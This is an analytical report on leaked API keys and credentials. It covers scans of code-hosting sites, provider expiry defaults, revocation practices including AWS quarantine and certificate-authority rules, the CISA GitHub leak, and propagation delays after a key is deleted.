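Another scan, by GitGuardian, tested leaked private keys for GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub repositories under their own identity. Each App uses its private key to obtain access tokens. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian started with more than 500,000 leaked private keys of all sorts and picked out 4,802 that appeared in a GitHub setting next to an App's identification number. Of these, 474 keys, belonging to 440 Apps, still worked.

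These keys never expire and work until someone deletes them by hand, yet only 10% of GitGuardian's 4,802 were live, compared with 64% or 88% in the retests of other credentials. The retests began with keys that had worked at least once. GitGuardian's sample may include keys that were already dead when they leaked, and keys that appeared near the ID number of an App they didn't belong to, so the 10% figure can't be used to estimate how many owners deleted their leaked keys.

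One key, belonging to a testing tool called Crusher.dev, leaked in 2020 and still works, although nobody has maintained the project for three years. Anyone who still has the App installed could have private code stolen. Another key leaked in January 2024 and gave access to about 300 organisations until GitGuardian alerted the maintainer, who replaced it. Of the affected Apps, 59% had only one installation, which suggests they were small internal tools that their makers could easily forget.

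### Gitee, GitLab and Bitbucket

In October 2026, Ben Zimmermann, an independent researcher, published a scan of Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site. According to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026), Zimmermann searched 7.25 million repositories, including all their earlier versions, and found 26,400 credentials that still worked. Some dated from the late 2000s, but 12,242 came from 2025. If at least 4% came from 2026, the median key was less than two years old, compared with about three years for GitHub.

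This doesn't show that Gitee's users revoke old keys faster, because the mix of services is different and new services can't have old keys. The largest group was 9,473 key pairs for Alibaba Cloud, but the scan also found 3,170 keys for DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023. Zimmermann didn't give the dates of the tests, so nobody else can work out the keys' exact ages. He sent lists of keys to the services with the most exposed keys but didn't contact the programmers, and when he published he hadn't confirmed that anyone had revoked a key.

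Marshall scanned GitLab and Bitbucket in the same way, apparently for the project whose keys Truffle tested again six months later. Measured against the number of repositories, the four sites are fairly close:

| Site | Repositories | Live keys | Live keys per 1,000 repositories | Earlier versions included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (The Stack v3) | 224 million | 543,699 | 2.4 | No |
| Gitee | 7.25 million | 26,400 | 3.6 | Yes |
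| GitLab | 5.6 million | 17,430 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Bitbucket | 2.6 million | 6,212 | 2.4 | Yes |

GitHub would probably move up the table if its scan had included earlier versions. On Bitbucket, several hundred leaked keys still work from each year since 2018. On GitLab, the number rises steeply from year to year, which Marshall suggests is due to the boom in AI development. As with GitHub, part of the rise is because older keys have had longer to stop working. For the same reason, the steady count on Bitbucket may mean that fewer keys are leaked there each year.

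### Time exposed and time valid

A key is exposed from the day outsiders can first read it until the day they no longer can. It is valid from its creation until the provider stops accepting it. Removing a key from a page ends the exposure but does not invalidate the key, so the period that matters for security runs from the first exposure until the key stops working.

In the website study by Demir and colleagues, the number of keys on the monitored sites fell by half within two weeks of the first emails, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. After 172 days, the number of keys on display had risen to 1,019, although more of them had stopped working. The researchers think that sites had republished keys by accident.

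The studies that give ages for their live keys don't all start the count at the same point:

| Study | The count starts when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truffle Security, The Stack v3 | the file last changed | approximate time exposed |
| Demir and colleagues, websites | the key first appears in a recording of the page | time exposed, up to five years |
| Zimmermann, Gitee | a programmer saved the change containing the key | time since the key entered the code, even if someone has since deleted it there |
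| Marshall, GitLab and Bitbucket | a programmer saved the change containing the key | the same |
| Truffle's retest of AWS keys | the owner created the key | time valid so far |

The median of 1,831 days for AWS keys therefore can't be compared directly with the corrected 1,138 days for The Stack v3. The Stack v3 figure includes time in private only if the owner published the file some time after last changing it.

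## Which keys expire by default

Whether a new API key expires depends largely on how the provider lets developers create it. Some providers fill in an expiration date, some make the developer choose, and some don't offer one. A key from 2009 can still work today only if nobody set it to expire before now.

The widest comparison is in Vashisht's *Keys That Never Die*. Identra, an identity-security company, checked the official documentation of 19 platforms on 12 July 2026, covering 20 kinds of credential because GitHub has two. Seven of the 20 expire by default. Five are documented as never expiring unless someone revokes them or opts in to rotation. The documentation gives no default for the other eight.

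Vashisht rightly doesn't count those eight as keys that never expire, because when a manual mentions no default, the form may still have either a date or "never" filled in. The audit also covers only documentation, not customers' choices, so it can't show what share of the keys in use have an end date.

### Documented never to expire

AWS does not let customers set an expiry date for long-term access keys. AWS's *Secure access keys* states that these keys never expire and stay valid until the customer revokes them by hand. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* mentions no setting for an end date and advises customers to review, update and delete keys regularly.

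AWS access keys can't expire, so somebody must have switched off the 12% that no longer worked in Truffle Security's retest, or closed the accounts they belonged to. The same is true of the AWS keys that stopped working within five days in GitGuardian's data, assuming the company counted only long-term keys.

Google Cloud's service account keys stay valid until someone deletes them, unless the customer has set a limit. An access token for an app on Slack, the workplace chat service, never expires unless the developer turns on rotation, according to Slack's *Using token rotation*. With rotation on, each token lasts 12 hours and the app has to keep fetching new ones. Slack applies the same default to app-level tokens, which represent an app across a whole organisation.

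The other two credentials in this group are Salesforce refresh tokens and HubSpot private app tokens. HubSpot emails administrators after 180 days to remind them to replace the token, but the old one keeps working if they ignore the email.

### No default documented

Anthropic makes the developer choose a lifetime for each key: 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or Never. It intends Never for keys that the owner keeps in a secrets manager and rotates. The manual doesn't list a preselected option. Nobody can change a key's expiration date after the key is created.

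OpenAI's entry in the audit is out of date. Vashisht found no expiry mechanism in the OpenAI documentation that Identra could open, but OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety*, updated in October 2026, says developers can set an expiry date for project keys and strongly recommends doing so. It still doesn't state a default expiry period.

OpenAI's Admin keys manage ChatGPT workspaces and can't run models. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns that their expiry can default to Never. A custom lifetime can't exceed 365 days, so a customer who wants a key to last longer must choose one that never expires.

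Mistral, a French AI company not included in Identra's audit, lets developers create a key without an end date unless an administrator has set a limit, according to its *API key expiration policy*. GitHub also makes the end date optional for its classic tokens, though it "highly" recommends one. At both companies, a developer who leaves the date out apparently gets a key with no end date, though neither manual describes the form's initial setting.

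### Expiring by default

If a GitLab user creates a token without entering an expiry date, it expires after 365 days, according to GitLab's *Personal access tokens*. One user complained in GitLab's issue tracker that the form accepts an empty date without warning, so users assume the token will not expire.

npm's limits are much tighter. Since October 2025, new tokens that can publish packages have lasted seven days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most, where previously there was no maximum. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) gives the reason: attackers often use long-lived tokens to slip malicious code into packages that other programs rely on.

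The default expiry of GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which give access only to chosen projects, is less certain. Vashisht gives it as 30 days, but in GitHub's manual that figure applies to links that pre-fill the form for creating a token. For the ordinary form, GitHub tells developers to select an expiry and allows tokens that never expire.

The option to create a token that never expires is fairly new. GitHub (2024) added it to its newer type of token, for personal projects, because developers had said they needed it before they could give up classic tokens. This counts against Vashisht's view that newer types of credential almost always expire and older ones almost never do. The AI companies, whose keys are all fairly recent, don't fit the pattern well either.

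A client secret in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, is a password that an application uses to prove who it is. Vashisht reports that it must expire within 24 months. This limit applies in the web portal, but o365info's *Create unlimited Client Secret in Microsoft Entra ID* shows how to create a secret without a time limit through PowerShell, a command-line tool. o365reports also mentions longer lifetimes through PowerShell. Microsoft recommends six months and has announced a plan to apply the 24-month limit in both the portal and PowerShell.

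### The providers compared

| Credential | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime allowed | Can an administrator impose a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Documented never to expire | Unlimited | No setting documented |
| Google Cloud service account key | Documented never to expire | Unlimited | Yes, for new keys |
| Slack app token | Documented never to expire; 12 hours with rotation | Unlimited | No setting documented; the app's developer decides |
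| GitHub classic token | No default documented | Unlimited | Yes, from 1 to 366 days |
| OpenAI project key | No default documented | Unlimited | Yes |
| Anthropic API key | No default documented; the developer must choose | Unlimited | Yes |
| Mistral API key | No default documented | Unlimited | Yes, for new keys |
| GitHub fine-grained token | 30 days in pre-filled forms | Unlimited for personal projects; 366 days for organisations, unless an administrator relaxes this | Yes, from 1 to 366 days |
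| GitLab personal access token | 365 days | 365 days, or 400 with an optional feature; unlimited if an administrator stops requiring end dates | Yes, in the most expensive edition |
| npm token that can publish | 7 days | 90 days | No setting documented |
| Microsoft Entra client secret | End date required in the portal | 24 months in the portal, longer through PowerShell | Yes |

Only npm's publishing tokens have a maximum with no documented way around it.

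The last column is more favourable than Identra's audit, which found a documented administrator limit for nine of its 20 credentials. OpenAI now lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for the whole organisation or a single project. GitHub has offered limits for both its token types since 2024, but Vashisht lists classic tokens as impossible to limit. The mistake probably comes from GitHub's manual, which says classic tokens have no expiration requirement. That describes the default, not what an organisation can impose. Counting OpenAI's keys and GitHub's classic tokens raises the total to 11 of 20.

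AWS (2025) introduced a control that lets administrators cap the lifetime of long-term keys for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Customers still can't set an expiry date on ordinary access keys, even though these may be able to rent servers and delete databases, while a Bedrock key can only call a language model.

Most of these limits are off by default, including Mistral's and, according to Practical 365's *Management Policies for Apps and Service Principals at Tenant and App Level*, Entra's. Some organisations do use them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, makes all its staff's GitHub tokens expire after 90 days, according to its *Automated PAT Expiration*.

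### What a new limit does to old keys

Administrators who set a maximum key lifetime are often worried about existing keys, and providers differ widely in how they treat those. For example, a company might set a 90-day maximum after finding that its developers have been creating keys without end dates since 2023.

Mistral's limit on key lifetimes applies only to new keys, and Mistral sets no deadline for replacing older keys that exceed it. A forgotten key from 2023 would still work in 2030 if nobody revoked it. Google Cloud's limit also covers only new keys.

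If a company on GitHub limited token lifetimes, its members' old tokens would immediately stop working on the company's resources. But *Como configurar uma política de token de acesso pessoal para a organização*, GitHub's manual page on these limits, says the policy doesn't revoke or disable the tokens, so a thief could still use one on the developer's personal projects. The developer finds out about the limit when a program's requests start to fail.

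GitLab enforces lifetime limits most strictly. Three hours after an administrator sets a maximum token lifetime, it revokes every existing token that has no expiration date or one beyond the limit, according to GitLab's *Account and limit settings*. The delay gives the administrator time to undo a mistake.

A provider can also shorten the life of keys it has already issued. On 10 October 2025, GitHub told npm users that existing tokens would keep their expiry dates. Less than four weeks later, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) announced that every existing token with permission to publish would expire within 90 days, by 3 February 2026.

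### Whom the key belongs to

A key with no end date can still stop working when its owner leaves, if the provider ties it to a person. Anthropic's three types of key differ mainly in what they are tied to. A personal key acts as the person who created it, and a service account key acts as a service account. A workspace key, the oldest type, belongs only to its workspace, which is a section of the customer's account.

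Suppose a developer creates one of each, all with the expiry set to Never:

| What happens | Personal key | Service account key | Workspace key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer loses access to the organisation | Stops | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Someone archives the service account | Keeps working | Stops | Keeps working |
| Someone archives the workspace | Stops if it works only there | Stops if it works only there | Stops |
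| Nobody does anything | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |

A developer who later rejoins the organisation has to create a new personal key because the old one stays invalid. Anthropic recommends personal and service account keys over workspace keys so that a key doesn't accidentally keep working after the person or program it belongs to is gone.

Other providers also tie keys to people. A GitHub token becomes inactive when its user loses access to the relevant project or organisation. An npm token never has more rights than its user, so it loses its rights over a package when the user does.

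Some keys stop working when their owner is removed from an account, but someone has to remove that person. AWS tells customers to delete a departing employee's user record, but if the customer forgets, the employee's access keys keep working. This protection also does little for hobby projects, where the developer owns the account and no employer will remove them.

A personal key stops working when its owner leaves, so Anthropic advises customers to use service accounts for shared or unattended programs. The disadvantage is that a service account's key keeps working when employees leave. If the developer set it never to expire, it works until somebody deletes it or archives the account or workspace, which may not occur to anyone if the program runs unattended.

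GitLab makes a similar exception by letting customers create service account tokens with no expiry date, even though ordinary users' tokens must have one by default. GitLab (2023) suggested this for automated work when it introduced mandatory expiry dates. The exception prevents yearly token expiry from interrupting unattended programs, but their tokens are also among the easiest to forget.

### The case for mandatory expiry

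How far an end date limits the damage from an unnoticed leak depends on the key's lifetime. If a key lasts *L* days and is equally likely to leak on any of them, a thief has *L*/2 days on average before it expires:

- 3.5 days for npm's default of 7 days
- 45 days for npm's maximum of 90 days
- about six months for GitLab's default of 365 days

In GitGuardian's longest retest, 64% of the 2022 keys still worked. Even a one-year maximum lifetime would have made all the 2022 keys expire by the end of 2023, more than two years before that test.

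Vashisht argues that an expiration date makes someone confirm from time to time that a program still needs its access. Without one, nobody has to approve the key again, and eventually nobody remembers who is responsible for it.

Security standards often call for replacing keys regularly. Tenable's *1.7 Ensure User-Managed/External Keys for Service Accounts Are Rotated Every 90 Days* reproduces a rule from the Center for Internet Security, which publishes checklists for securing computer systems. The rule is meant to protect against the use of old keys that may have been lost, cracked or stolen. But it doesn't make keys expire, so a Google key still works if its owner misses the deadline.

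An expiry date prevents more harm when thieves are slow to use a leaked key. Google Cloud argues that an attacker may take days or weeks to find one, by which time the owner may have replaced it. But one attacker used a leaked key to start 140 Amazon servers overnight, which even npm's default expiry of seven days probably wouldn't have prevented. AWS reports that in the incidents its response team sees, attackers most often get in through exposed long-term credentials. It doesn't say how old those keys were, so it's unclear how many of the attacks an expiry date would have stopped.

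### The case against

The main objection to expiring keys is that a program stops working when its key expires. GitLab's removal of tokens without an end date was a large test of this. It announced the change in September 2022, and in May 2023 it gave all existing tokens of this kind an end date of 14 May 2024 or later. It also added email warnings seven days and one day before a token expires.

Many customers were still unprepared when the tokens on GitLab's public site expired at midnight. Users reported authentication failures, according to GitLab's incident record, *2024-05-14* (2024). Some programs kept retrying with their expired tokens until GitLab's defences against attackers blocked them. GitLab had to raise the threshold for blocking from 30 failed attempts in three minutes to 500 in one minute, and shorten the block from an hour to 15 minutes.

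*PSA*, a series of messages from Beaupré to colleagues at the Tor Project, describes how the change affected the organisation, which makes software for anonymous browsing and runs its own copy of GitLab. Its administrators had noticed the change in January 2024 but found no good workaround. Beaupré complained that it was breaking many things in many places, and that staff would have to repair them again every year because the new tokens would expire too. GitLab 17.4 later let administrators stop requiring end dates, and Beaupré promptly did so.

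In July 2024, GitLab also stopped adding expiry dates to existing tokens when customers upgraded their own servers from versions older than 16.0. Vashisht's example of GitLab as a company that abolished non-expiring tokens outright is therefore out of date.

Google Cloud's *Secure service account keys* similarly advises customers who run Google's software on their own premises to replace keys regularly rather than set end dates in production, where an expired key could cause an accidental outage. For Google Cloud itself, Google recommends monitoring the age of keys and warning developers when one is due for replacement. Both methods avoid sudden failures, but they require someone to keep watching the keys, which nobody does for a forgotten key.

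Providers can make replacing a key less risky by letting two keys work at once. According to Oracle's *Use API Keys for OCI Generative AI Models* (2026), each key for its AI service has two interchangeable secrets with separate expiration dates. A program using the key can therefore switch to one secret before the other expires. AWS allows two access keys per user, and Google Cloud allows up to ten keys per service account.

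Beaupré's more basic objection is that GitLab had been making tokens easier to renew automatically, which defeats the purpose of an end date. This is partly right. If a program renews its own token, nobody has to confirm that the program still needs access, so Vashisht's reason for expiry no longer applies. But an old copy of the token in a log or a public file still stops working, so expiry still protects against most old leaks.

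Expiry does not stop a thief who can renew the token. GitLab lets a program exchange a token for a new one that lasts a week, and it recognised that someone with a leaked token could do this repeatedly, so it checks whether the same token is submitted twice. If a thief renews a stolen token and the owner later tries to renew the original, GitLab revokes the thief's new one. But if the owner has forgotten the token, nobody submits it a second time, and the thief can presumably keep renewing it every week.

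## Who finds out about a leaked key and who revokes it

An API key without an end date usually works until its owner or provider revokes it, and neither is likely to do so without hearing of the leak. Suppose a programmer at a consulting firm uploads a client's key to a public GitHub repository. A scanner has to recognise the string as a key, somebody has to tell a person or company that can revoke it, and that person or company has to decide that revoking it is worth the trouble. This process can fail because the programmer gets the warning but the client owns the account.

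### Warnings to programmers

GitHub's push protection blocks uploads of recognisable keys. By default, it covers more than 200 types of token from over 180 providers, according to Truffle Security. When GitHub's secret scanning finds a key in public code, GitHub informs the provider that issued it, and alerts the repository's administrators if they have turned alerts on.

GitGuardian runs a free warning service, separate from GitHub's, that emails programmers who publish credentials. GitGuardian says it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025, 47% more than the year before. That is about one email for every eleven credentials it found on GitHub in 2025, although one email may cover several credentials.

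Both kinds of warning go to whoever published the key or runs the repository. That works for a hobbyist with a single account, but less well for a consulting firm that holds its clients' keys. GitGuardian traced 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to programmers at 13 consulting firms, and estimates that these leaks could affect 1,203 client companies. A client may hear of a leak only if the firm passes on the warning.

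### GitHub's partner programme

The provider can look up which account a key belongs to and contact the client directly. GitHub's partner programme exists for this purpose. Providers that join tell GitHub what their keys look like, and GitHub sends them any matching strings it finds in public code.

*How we detect and notify users about leaked Datadog credentials* (Denardou, 2023) describes how Datadog, a company whose software monitors other companies' servers, finds out about leaked keys. Datadog gave GitHub a regular expression describing the pattern of characters in a key, and some detection rules. When GitHub reports a match, Datadog tests whether the key is valid and, if it is, notifies the customer. GitGuardian sends Datadog similar reports.

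GitHub advises partners to treat every reported key as compromised, but the programme does not require them to revoke it. Truffle Security thinks this helps explain why keys from partner companies still work years after they leaked, including an AWS key in a file last changed in November 2009. That key is a weak example because it was added long before GitHub began looking for keys, and GitHub may never have reported it to AWS.

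The programme is also limited to code on GitHub. KeyDrop, a project that tries to do the same for the rest of the web, is described in Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. Its founder, the security researcher Silas Cutler, has arranged to send automated reports to Google, OpenAI and Stripe. Amazon, GitLab and PayPal ask for emails, and Microsoft has a web portal, so somebody has to write and read each report. Cutler believes that providers would receive many more reports if they all accepted automated ones.

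By September 2025, KeyDrop had recorded 4,700 sightings of OpenAI keys, involving only 103 different keys. That is an average of about 46 sightings per key, though some may be of the same page on different days. Persuading website owners to delete every copy would take many emails, while OpenAI can disable all copies of a key at once.

### What providers do with a leaked key

Providers that learn of a leak respond very differently:

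| Provider | Response to a leaked key | Left to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deactivates it and emails the user | Replacing it |
| GitHub, for its own tokens | Revokes it | Replacing it |
| Google Cloud, for service account keys | Disables it | Replacing it |
| AWS | Restricts what it can do and notifies the customer | Revoking and replacing it |
| Datadog (2023) | Notifies the customer | Revoking and replacing it |
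| OpenAI | Advises the owner to rotate it; no automatic response documented | Revoking and replacing it |

When GitHub reports a Claude key in a public repository, Anthropic automatically deactivates the key and then emails the user, according to Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*. Any program that depends on the key stops working without notice, but the key becomes useless even if nobody reads the email. If a key leaks anywhere else, Anthropic advises the owner to delete it immediately.

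In its guide to key safety, OpenAI tells owners who suspect a leak to rotate the key at once, but does not promise to disable it for them. OpenAI keys stopped working unusually fast in GitGuardian's five-day test, possibly because they were deactivated automatically or because their owners watched their bills closely. OpenAI also lets customers set a monthly spending limit that blocks further requests. This caps the loss even if nobody notices the leak, whereas a spending alert only helps if somebody reads it.

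Demir and colleagues cite Google Cloud as a provider that automatically disables leaked service account keys, but this has missed many of them. Such keys were the most common working credentials in Truffle Security's scan of public GitHub code. Perhaps Google acts only on new leaks, or perhaps some customers have opted out.

Datadog lets the customer decide whether to revoke a leaked key. It emails the person who created the key and any security contact the customer has named, and posts a notice in its product. If the creator's account is no longer active, the email goes to the customer's administrators instead. This fallback matters most for API keys, because they stay valid when a customer deactivates the account of the departing employee who created them. Datadog does revoke that person's application keys, which can read and change data.

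The argument for only notifying the customer is that the provider can't tell what revoking the key will break. Datadog shows customers whether anyone has used a key in the past 30 days, and Denardou recommends that owners finish replacing a key that is still in use before they revoke it. This avoids an outage, but the leaked key keeps working until the owner revokes it, which may never happen.

### AWS's quarantine

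AWS chose a compromise between disabling a leaked key and only reporting it. When AWS learns that a key is public, it attaches a quarantine policy to the user the key belongs to. It then opens a support case, posts a notice on the customer's dashboard and emails the account's security contact. The key stays valid, so quarantined keys still counted as live in Truffle Security's retest.

The policy is a public list of about 100 forbidden actions, which AWS last edited in March 2026. A quarantined user can't start new servers, which is what the attacker did in the case from Basak and colleagues. The user also can't create users or keys, change permissions, run AI models through Bedrock, or read or delete files in S3, Amazon's file storage. They can still do anything else they already had permission to do, including much of the routine management of existing systems.

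The policy leaves the customer's servers and files as they are, and AWS describes it as limiting fraud without affecting existing resources. But a program that uses the leaked key to read files from S3 will fail as soon as the quarantine begins, so the customer can still face some of the disruption AWS set out to avoid.

Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reports that in October 2024 AWS added about 29 actions to the quarantine policy's list of forbidden actions, but that the quarantine still restricts only a limited set. Such a list can only stop abuse that AWS has anticipated or already seen, whereas disabling the key would stop all use of it.

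The quarantine also makes cleaning up a little harder. The restricted user can't create, disable or delete keys, which stops a thief from making a spare one, but the owner must then manage the keys from a different login. The policy applies to the user, not the key, so a new key for the same user has the same restrictions. AWS tells customers not to remove the policy themselves and to follow the instructions in the support case.

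If the customer never opens the support case, the quarantined key remains in place. AWS's description of the process gives no deadline after which AWS deletes the key, so a temporary restriction can become permanent if the owner has forgotten the account.

### Why owners leave leaked keys alone

When explaining why teams don't revoke leaked keys, GitGuardian puts the most emphasis on their fear of breaking something. Teams copy a key into build systems, software packages and several repositories, and share it with colleagues and suppliers. To revoke it safely, the owner first has to find every copy that a program still uses, and many teams do nothing rather than risk an outage.

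The Shai-Hulud 2 attack, which spread through npm packages, shows how many copies of a key there can be. The malicious packages collected credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build systems rather than programmers' own computers. Not every copy is in use, but the owner has to check to find out which ones are.

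Some owners never hear about the leak. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of websites that exposed keys, sending several messages to each site at standard addresses such as those for security and abuse reports. Of their 9,746 emails, 58% bounced. Even after looking up some contacts by hand, they reached only 71% of the sites. Seventy recipients replied personally. Of the 53 who acknowledged the problem, 39 hadn't known about it.

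The other 14 or so had known about their leaked keys. One admitted that the issue "regrettably remained unaddressed". Another had disguised the keys so that scanners wouldn't flag them. These replies come from about 4% of the sites that the researchers reached, so the sites that didn't reply may have had other reasons for leaving keys exposed.

A few owners believed the key was harmless. One company publishes an AWS key on purpose because the key can only add data to a single stream, and accepts the risk that someone will send junk. Others were mistaken about what their keys could do. The developer of software for radio transmitters, which many drone and toy makers use, told the researchers that an exposed GitHub key could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the key gave full access, and promptly revoked it.

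Staff turnover makes it harder for a warning to reach someone who can act on it. One respondent said that a former developer was to blame for publishing all of the site's settings, and that colleagues then built the current site from a copy of the old code. A warning to that developer would have reached someone who could no longer fix anything. AWS's emails to the security contact on file have the same weakness if that contact has left and nobody has updated the account.

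Cost also affects whether anyone revokes a key. The typical account in Truffle Security's AWS data costs a few cents a month, and the time it takes to find and delete the key is worth far more than that.

Demir and colleagues found that the 50,000 most popular websites and those ranked below 500,000 revoked keys less often than the sites in between. They suggest that the largest sites use one key in many systems, while the smallest lack staff or expertise. If so, better warnings would do little for the largest sites, which need a way to replace the key without an outage.

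### A leak at the US cybersecurity agency

In May 2026, a leak at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on computer security, showed that warnings can take a long time to reach the people who need them. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that an employee of a CISA contractor had kept a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA". It contained administrative keys for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, which is meant for government work, and passwords for dozens of internal systems.

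| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The contractor creates the repository and from then on adds to it regularly |
| By 15 May 2026 | GitGuardian's alerts to the repository's owner have gone unanswered |
| 15 May 2026 | Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, contacts KrebsOnSecurity |
| Around 16 May 2026 | KrebsOnSecurity and the security firm Seralys notify CISA, and the GitHub account soon goes offline |
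| Around 18 May 2026 | The AWS keys stop working, about 48 hours after the account went offline |
| 18 May 2026 | KrebsOnSecurity publishes the story |

If the AWS keys were in the repository from the first day, they were usable for about 186 days after they leaked, and CISA apparently knew about the leak for only the last two or so. Once the agency knew, it acted far faster than most owners do. Even so, Philippe Caturegli, the founder of Seralys, could not explain why the keys still worked for two days after the repository was gone. Perhaps the agency needed that time to find out which systems relied on them. The two-day figure applies only to the AWS keys, and the passwords may have stayed valid for more or less time.

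The usual safeguards all depended on the contractor. GitHub's push protection would have blocked some of the files, but the contractor had switched it off. GitGuardian sent its alerts to the contractor. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, noted in a comment under the story that the repository also held certificates from a dozen security courses, so lack of training doesn't seem to explain the leak. Caturegli suspects the contractor was using GitHub to copy files between a work laptop and a home computer.

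CISA told KrebsOnSecurity that it had no indication that any sensitive data had been compromised. But Caturegli, an outsider, tested the keys and found that they gave extensive access to all three accounts. GitGuardian reached the agency only because one of its researchers approached a journalist, which isn't practical for the millions of other credentials that leak every year.

### Leaked certificates and the duty to revoke

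Website certificates are a clear example of what happens when the issuer of a credential has to revoke it. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Anyone who obtains the private half of that key may be able to impersonate the site. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to certificates and tried to have the still-valid certificates revoked.

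*Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,622 leaked keys that had a valid certificate on 12 September 2025. About a fifth of the keys from GitHub had leaked at least two years earlier. Certificate authorities had revoked only 80 certificates, and only three of those revocations were recorded as due to a compromised key.

The researchers first emailed the owners, sending more than 4,300 messages to 1,706 recipients, and got 54 replies. The paper reports a response rate of 9%, which is based on the 600 organisations that the researchers identified by name. The rate for all recipients is 3%. Even among the organisations whose identity was almost certain, only 36% replied.

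Specialists did little better. Two of 20 national computer-emergency teams replied within a week. The researchers also submitted nine reports to bug bounty programmes, through which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws. The programmes responded to three of the reports by asking for a demonstration that a leaked private key could do any harm, and closed three without acting.

A low reply rate doesn't prove that owners did nothing. In the website study, a national energy company and a supplier to a country's major banks both revoked their keys without answering Demir and colleagues. Some certificate owners may have done the same. But after three weeks the researchers asked nine authorities to revoke 2,193 of the certificates, so most were evidently still valid.

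Reporting the leaked keys to the certificate authorities worked much better. They revoked most of the certificates within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*. None of them would or could share the owners' contact details, but most offered to revoke the certificates directly. As proof, they asked for the leaked key or a message signed with it. The authorities said they also banned the keys, so owners can't use them for a new certificate.

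GitGuardian's 2026 report on leaked credentials goes too far, however, when it states that the authorities finally revoked everything. In January 2026, Ferry and colleagues looked up all 2,622 in Mozilla's database of revoked certificates:

| Status in January 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired, including any revoked earlier | 1,534 | 58% |
| Revoked and not yet expired | 484 | 18.5% |
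| Still valid | 84 | 3% |
| Outside the database's coverage | 520 | 20% |

The researchers then checked most of the last group online and found another 78 certificates that were still valid, bringing the total to at least 162, or 6%. The other 84 include 27 from small authorities that had failed to revoke them and six belonging to government bodies that never responded. GitGuardian's own figure of 97% "remediation" leaves out the 78 found online and counts certificates that merely expired as successes of the campaign.

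The larger authorities acted because their industry's rules require it. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which authorities and browser makers write together, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its private key has been compromised. Only very short-lived certificates are exempt. Authorities must also accept reports from outsiders at any hour and refuse to issue a new certificate for any key properly reported as compromised.

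Outsiders check whether authorities meet this deadline. Mozilla's *Let's Encrypt* (2020), an entry in the browser maker's public bug tracker, records a complaint that the authority Let's Encrypt revoked some certificates about 28 minutes late. Such complaints matter to an authority because browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust, and website owners won't want certificates from an authority that browsers reject.

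API key providers have almost the opposite incentives. If a provider revokes a leaked key and breaks a customer's payment system, the customer will complain. If it leaves the key active, the customer often bears the loss, and GitHub's programme doesn't penalise the provider for inaction. A provider that receives one of its own working keys from GitHub has all the proof of a leak it needs to revoke the key.

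A 24-hour rule for API keys would have drawbacks, though. Mozilla's *DigiCert*, another entry in the bug tracker, describes an authority that delayed a revocation because several major customers were struggling to replace their certificates in time. One commenter complained that authorities offer the same excuses whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. Revoking the leaked certificates probably caused less trouble, because the researchers could confirm that websites were using only 35% of them. Revoking API keys within 24 hours could disrupt more programs if a larger share of the keys is in use.

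### How fast a response needs to be

Denardou points out that GitGuardian can find a key on GitHub within seconds, and that an attacker may act very soon after a leak as well. In the case from Basak and colleagues, the attacker had finished by the next morning. One incident doesn't show how fast thieves usually are, but it is a useful benchmark for the responses:

| Response | How quickly the credentials stopped working |
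|---|---|
| GitGuardian emails programmers | 2.6% within an hour, 8.4% within five days |
| Demir and colleagues email website owners | 26% within two weeks |
| Researchers notify certificate authorities | Most within 48 hours |
| KrebsOnSecurity and Seralys notify CISA | The AWS keys, about 48 hours after the repository went offline |

None of these would reliably have stopped a thief who needed only one night. To stop such a thief, the provider has to disable or restrict the key automatically, as Anthropic and AWS do, or GitHub has to block the upload.

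Not every thief acts that quickly, as Google Cloud argues, and CISA reported no sign of a compromise after about six months of exposure. Revoking a key late still cuts off a thief who already has it, unless the thief has used it to create another key. AWS's quarantine blocks the creation of new keys, but this only helps if AWS notices the leak before the thief does.

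## How long a deleted key keeps working

When an owner deletes a leaked key, the provider may keep accepting it for seconds or minutes. A 2026 test found that ordinary Google API keys worked for up to 23 minutes after deletion. A thief who has used a key to obtain a separate token or session can sometimes keep access for many hours after the key stops working.

### Why deletion takes time

Large providers answer requests from data centres all over the world. If every server had to check one central list of keys, each request would take longer, and a fault in that list could stop the whole service, so the servers use copies. When a key is deleted from the central list, each server keeps accepting it until the change spreads to that server's copy, a process engineers call propagation.

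AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* gives two reasons for the delay in IAM, the AWS system that manages users, keys and permissions. Data takes time to travel between servers and regions. Servers also cache recent answers to avoid looking them up again, and may use an old answer until it times out. The guide gives no figure for how long either delay lasts.

Providers publish some figures for related systems. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, permission policy changes typically take effect in about two minutes, while group membership changes take from several minutes to hours. Removing someone from a group is generally slower than adding them, which is worse for security than the reverse. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, changes in the AWS service that manages encryption keys usually spread within seconds but sometimes take several minutes.

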